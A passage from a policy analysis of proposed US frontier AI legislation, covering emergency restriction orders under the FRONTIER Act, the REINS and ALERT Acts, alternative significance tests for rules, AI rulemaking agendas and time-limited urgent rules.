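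The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. The order would last at most 45 days.

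To continue the restriction, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with a written finding that the risk existed. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, the developer could challenge the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. This is a large gap for an industry in which a few weeks can matter. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 lasted 18 days, so under section 8 they could have ended before a court considered whether the department had good evidence.

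Anthropic would still have been better off in some ways. The department never explained its restrictions in June. Section 8 would have required it to describe the danger, give its preliminary reasons and state what would have to change for the order to end.

Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other measure taken on that ground. But officials could still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign government. If officials gave no reason, as in June, the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was their actual reason.

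### How the revised bill may differ

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised the full text later, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days afterwards that the text had still not appeared. According to the summary, the updated version replaces the ban on state requirements with a federal minimum, so states could keep stricter laws.

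This change would reduce the harm from a threshold that can only rise. If the Under Secretary raised the federal figure to 10^27 operations, California's and New York's laws could still cover models above 10^26. States could also regulate in the meantime if the federal rules were late.

According to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's reporting, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Neither article mentions a change to the rulemaking procedures. New audit duties would give the Under Secretary more to write and make the lack of funding more serious unless Trahan also fixed that.

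Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### How much other proposals leave to officials

Anthropic published an outline for a federal transparency law in July 2025. It suggested covering developers with yearly revenue of about $100 million, or yearly research and capital spending of about $1 billion, and called for periodic reviews of those figures. The outline focused on developers' duties and did not set out a rulemaking procedure for changing them.

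The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a much stronger regulator in its 2024 model bill: a federal agency that would license the most advanced AI systems. The agency would have to decide what applicants must prove and when to refuse them, so rulemaking procedures would matter more under that bill than under one that mainly requires developers to publish documents.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would give officials even more power. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and has the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust that figure every year. Companies could not train covered systems or release new ones until the department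 was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

This reverses the effect of delay. Late licensing rules under the FRONTIER Act would postpone the largest developers' assessments, so those developers would have little reason to complain. Under the Casar bill, they would have strong reason to want the department to finish. But if Congress did not provide enough money to staff the department, the pause could continue for years, even if the department's experts thought development could safely resume.

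### The REINS Act

Republicans in Congress have long promoted two bills, neither specific to AI, that would give significance thresholds and agendas more legal force. Under the Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act, a major rule could take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. At present, Congress has to pass a resolution to stop a major rule. The House has passed versions of the bill several times, including in 2023, but none has become law.

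In the 2023 version, a major rule would fail unless Congress approved it within 70 session days, which can take about half a year. The president could let such a rule take effect for 90 calendar days in an emergency or for national security. Rules below the threshold would still take effect unless Congress disapproved them.

Whether a frontier AI rule is labeled major would therefore matter far more. The $0.75 million reporting duty described earlier would probably need no approval, but a rule that delayed new models could easily need it. An administration that badly wanted a rule would have a strong reason to find that it was not major. A developer could try to challenge that finding, because the bill would let courts check whether an agency had completed the required steps.

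Supporters argue that elected representatives should take responsibility for the most expensive rules. That argument has some force for frontier AI, where a rule could decide whether a company may sell its main product. But approval would not protect the rule in court, because the 2023 version states that a resolution of approval gives the agency no new statutory authority. A developer could still argue that Congress had never authorised the rule.

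The most serious problem is that either chamber could defeat a rule by doing nothing. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Under Secretary wrote the licensing rules it required. If OIRA found those rules to be major, one chamber could prevent the verification system from starting without voting to repeal the Act or explaining its objection. Either chamber could also block major rules that reduced regulation. From January, for example, Democratic majorities could refuse to approve a Republican administration's costly changes to existing AI rules.

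### The ALERT Act

The All Economic Regulations are Transparent (ALERT) Act would strengthen the agenda instead. Agencies would have to report to OIRA every month on each rule they expected to propose or finish in the next year. OIRA would post this information, and a rule could not take effect until its information had been online for at least six months. The House passed versions in 2014 and 2017 as parts of larger bills.

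The six-month requirement would not apply if an agency claimed good cause for skipping notice and comment. The president could waive it by executive order on grounds similar to those in the REINS Act.

The six-month wait might not delay an ordinary frontier AI rule, because an agency that posted its plan when it began drafting would finish long after the six months had passed. The wait could delay the FRONTIER Act's first rules, however. If the Under Secretary took office two months after enactment and posted the plans that day, the rules could not take effect until about 240 days after enactment, even if the office managed to issue them by day 180.

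The ALERT Act would have mattered more for the chip rule of November 2026, which did not match the agenda. BIS would have had to post accurate information about the new rule by May or get the president to waive the waiting period on national security grounds. Either way, the public would have learned more than it did from the agenda.

However, agencies could post a vague entry for every rule they might want. An agency could satisfy the six-month wait with an entry called "AI security requirements", from which developers would learn almost nothing. Restarting the six months after every change would prevent this, but it would also discourage agencies from improving a rule after public comment.

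### Significance tests based on severity or control over release

A frontier AI bill could instead set its own significance test, such as one based on how bad an accident could be, without multiplying the harm by a guessed probability. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran OIRA, made the related argument in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) that regulators should pay particular attention to the most catastrophic outcomes when they can't estimate how likely they are.

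The FRONTIER Act, like the RAISE Act, defines catastrophic risk partly by the scale of a single incident, such as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Congress could treat a rule as significant if it would substantially raise or lower the risk of such an incident. Repealing an important safeguard would then require the same analysis as introducing it.

But almost every important rule under the FRONTIER Act is supposed to reduce catastrophic risk. A test that nearly all of them met would not help officials decide where to spend their time, and it could delay a cheap reporting rule as much as an expensive one. Congress could limit these problems by requiring only a break-even analysis for these rules, which might take a few pages for a reporting duty.

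Another possible test is whether a rule gives officials a new power to block, delay or set conditions on a model's release, or takes such a power away. Nobody would have to estimate a dollar figure, and a developer could usually tell from the text whether the rule qualified. South Korea already uses some non-monetary criteria, such as whether a regulation clearly restricts competition.

This test would separate a reporting duty from a release ban more reliably than a $100 million threshold does. It would also require the most procedure for the rules that could do the most to stop a dangerous model, and no analysis of a decision not to regulate. An agency might respond by using less formal kinds of pressure. For example, the voluntary testing system under Executive Order 14409 would not meet the test because it isn't a rule.

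### An AI agenda with reasons for surprises

Congress could require a single list of every agency's planned rules on frontier AI, updated during the year. This would build on OMB memorandum M-21-06 and the Administrative Conference's 2015 recommendation.

The list would be more useful if agencies had to explain why a rule was not on it. New York's agenda law already requires a statement about each unlisted rule. A federal version could require the agency to give a specific reason in the published rule, such as a newly discovered capability. It could also require the agency to name any other department that had directed the work, as BIS did for the chip rule.

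One drawback of early notice is that companies can act before a rule takes effect. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new US export controls. Similarly, a developer that saw a planned release test on an AI agenda could rush to release its model before the test became mandatory. Congress could let agencies leave such rules off the agenda and explain why afterwards, but this exception would cover many of the rules that developers most wanted to know about.

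### Urgent rules that expire

The FRONTIER Act puts time limits on emergency orders to single developers. Congress could do the same for urgent rules that apply to the whole industry. An agency would issue the rule immediately and take comments afterwards. The rule would lapse on a fixed date unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a final version. BIS's interim chip rules have no such time limit.

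Congress has let agencies issue temporary emergency rules before. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, OSHA can issue an emergency standard immediately if workers face a "grave danger", but it is supposed to replace it with a permanent standard within six months. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the government can ban a new drug for two years while it decides on a permanent ban, and can extend the temporary ban by one year if needed.

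Both laws show how a fixed date can go wrong. In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect healthcare workers from COVID-19. It withdrew most of the standard that December, while the pandemic continued, because it could not finish the permanent version in time. An industry that disliked an urgent AI rule could similarly delay the permanent version by flooding the agency with detailed comments, then wait for the urgent rule to lapse.

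In 2018, the government banned a whole class of fentanyl-like drugs for two years. Congress repeatedly extended the ban before making it permanent in 2025, so the original deadline did not force a decision.

The length of the limit would therefore matter a great deal. At the usual pace of about 500 days, urgent AI rules would mostly lapse under a six-month limit. An 18-month limit would give the agency about 550 days, but a developer that thought the rule was a mistake would have to follow it for a year and a half before the agency had to answer its objections.
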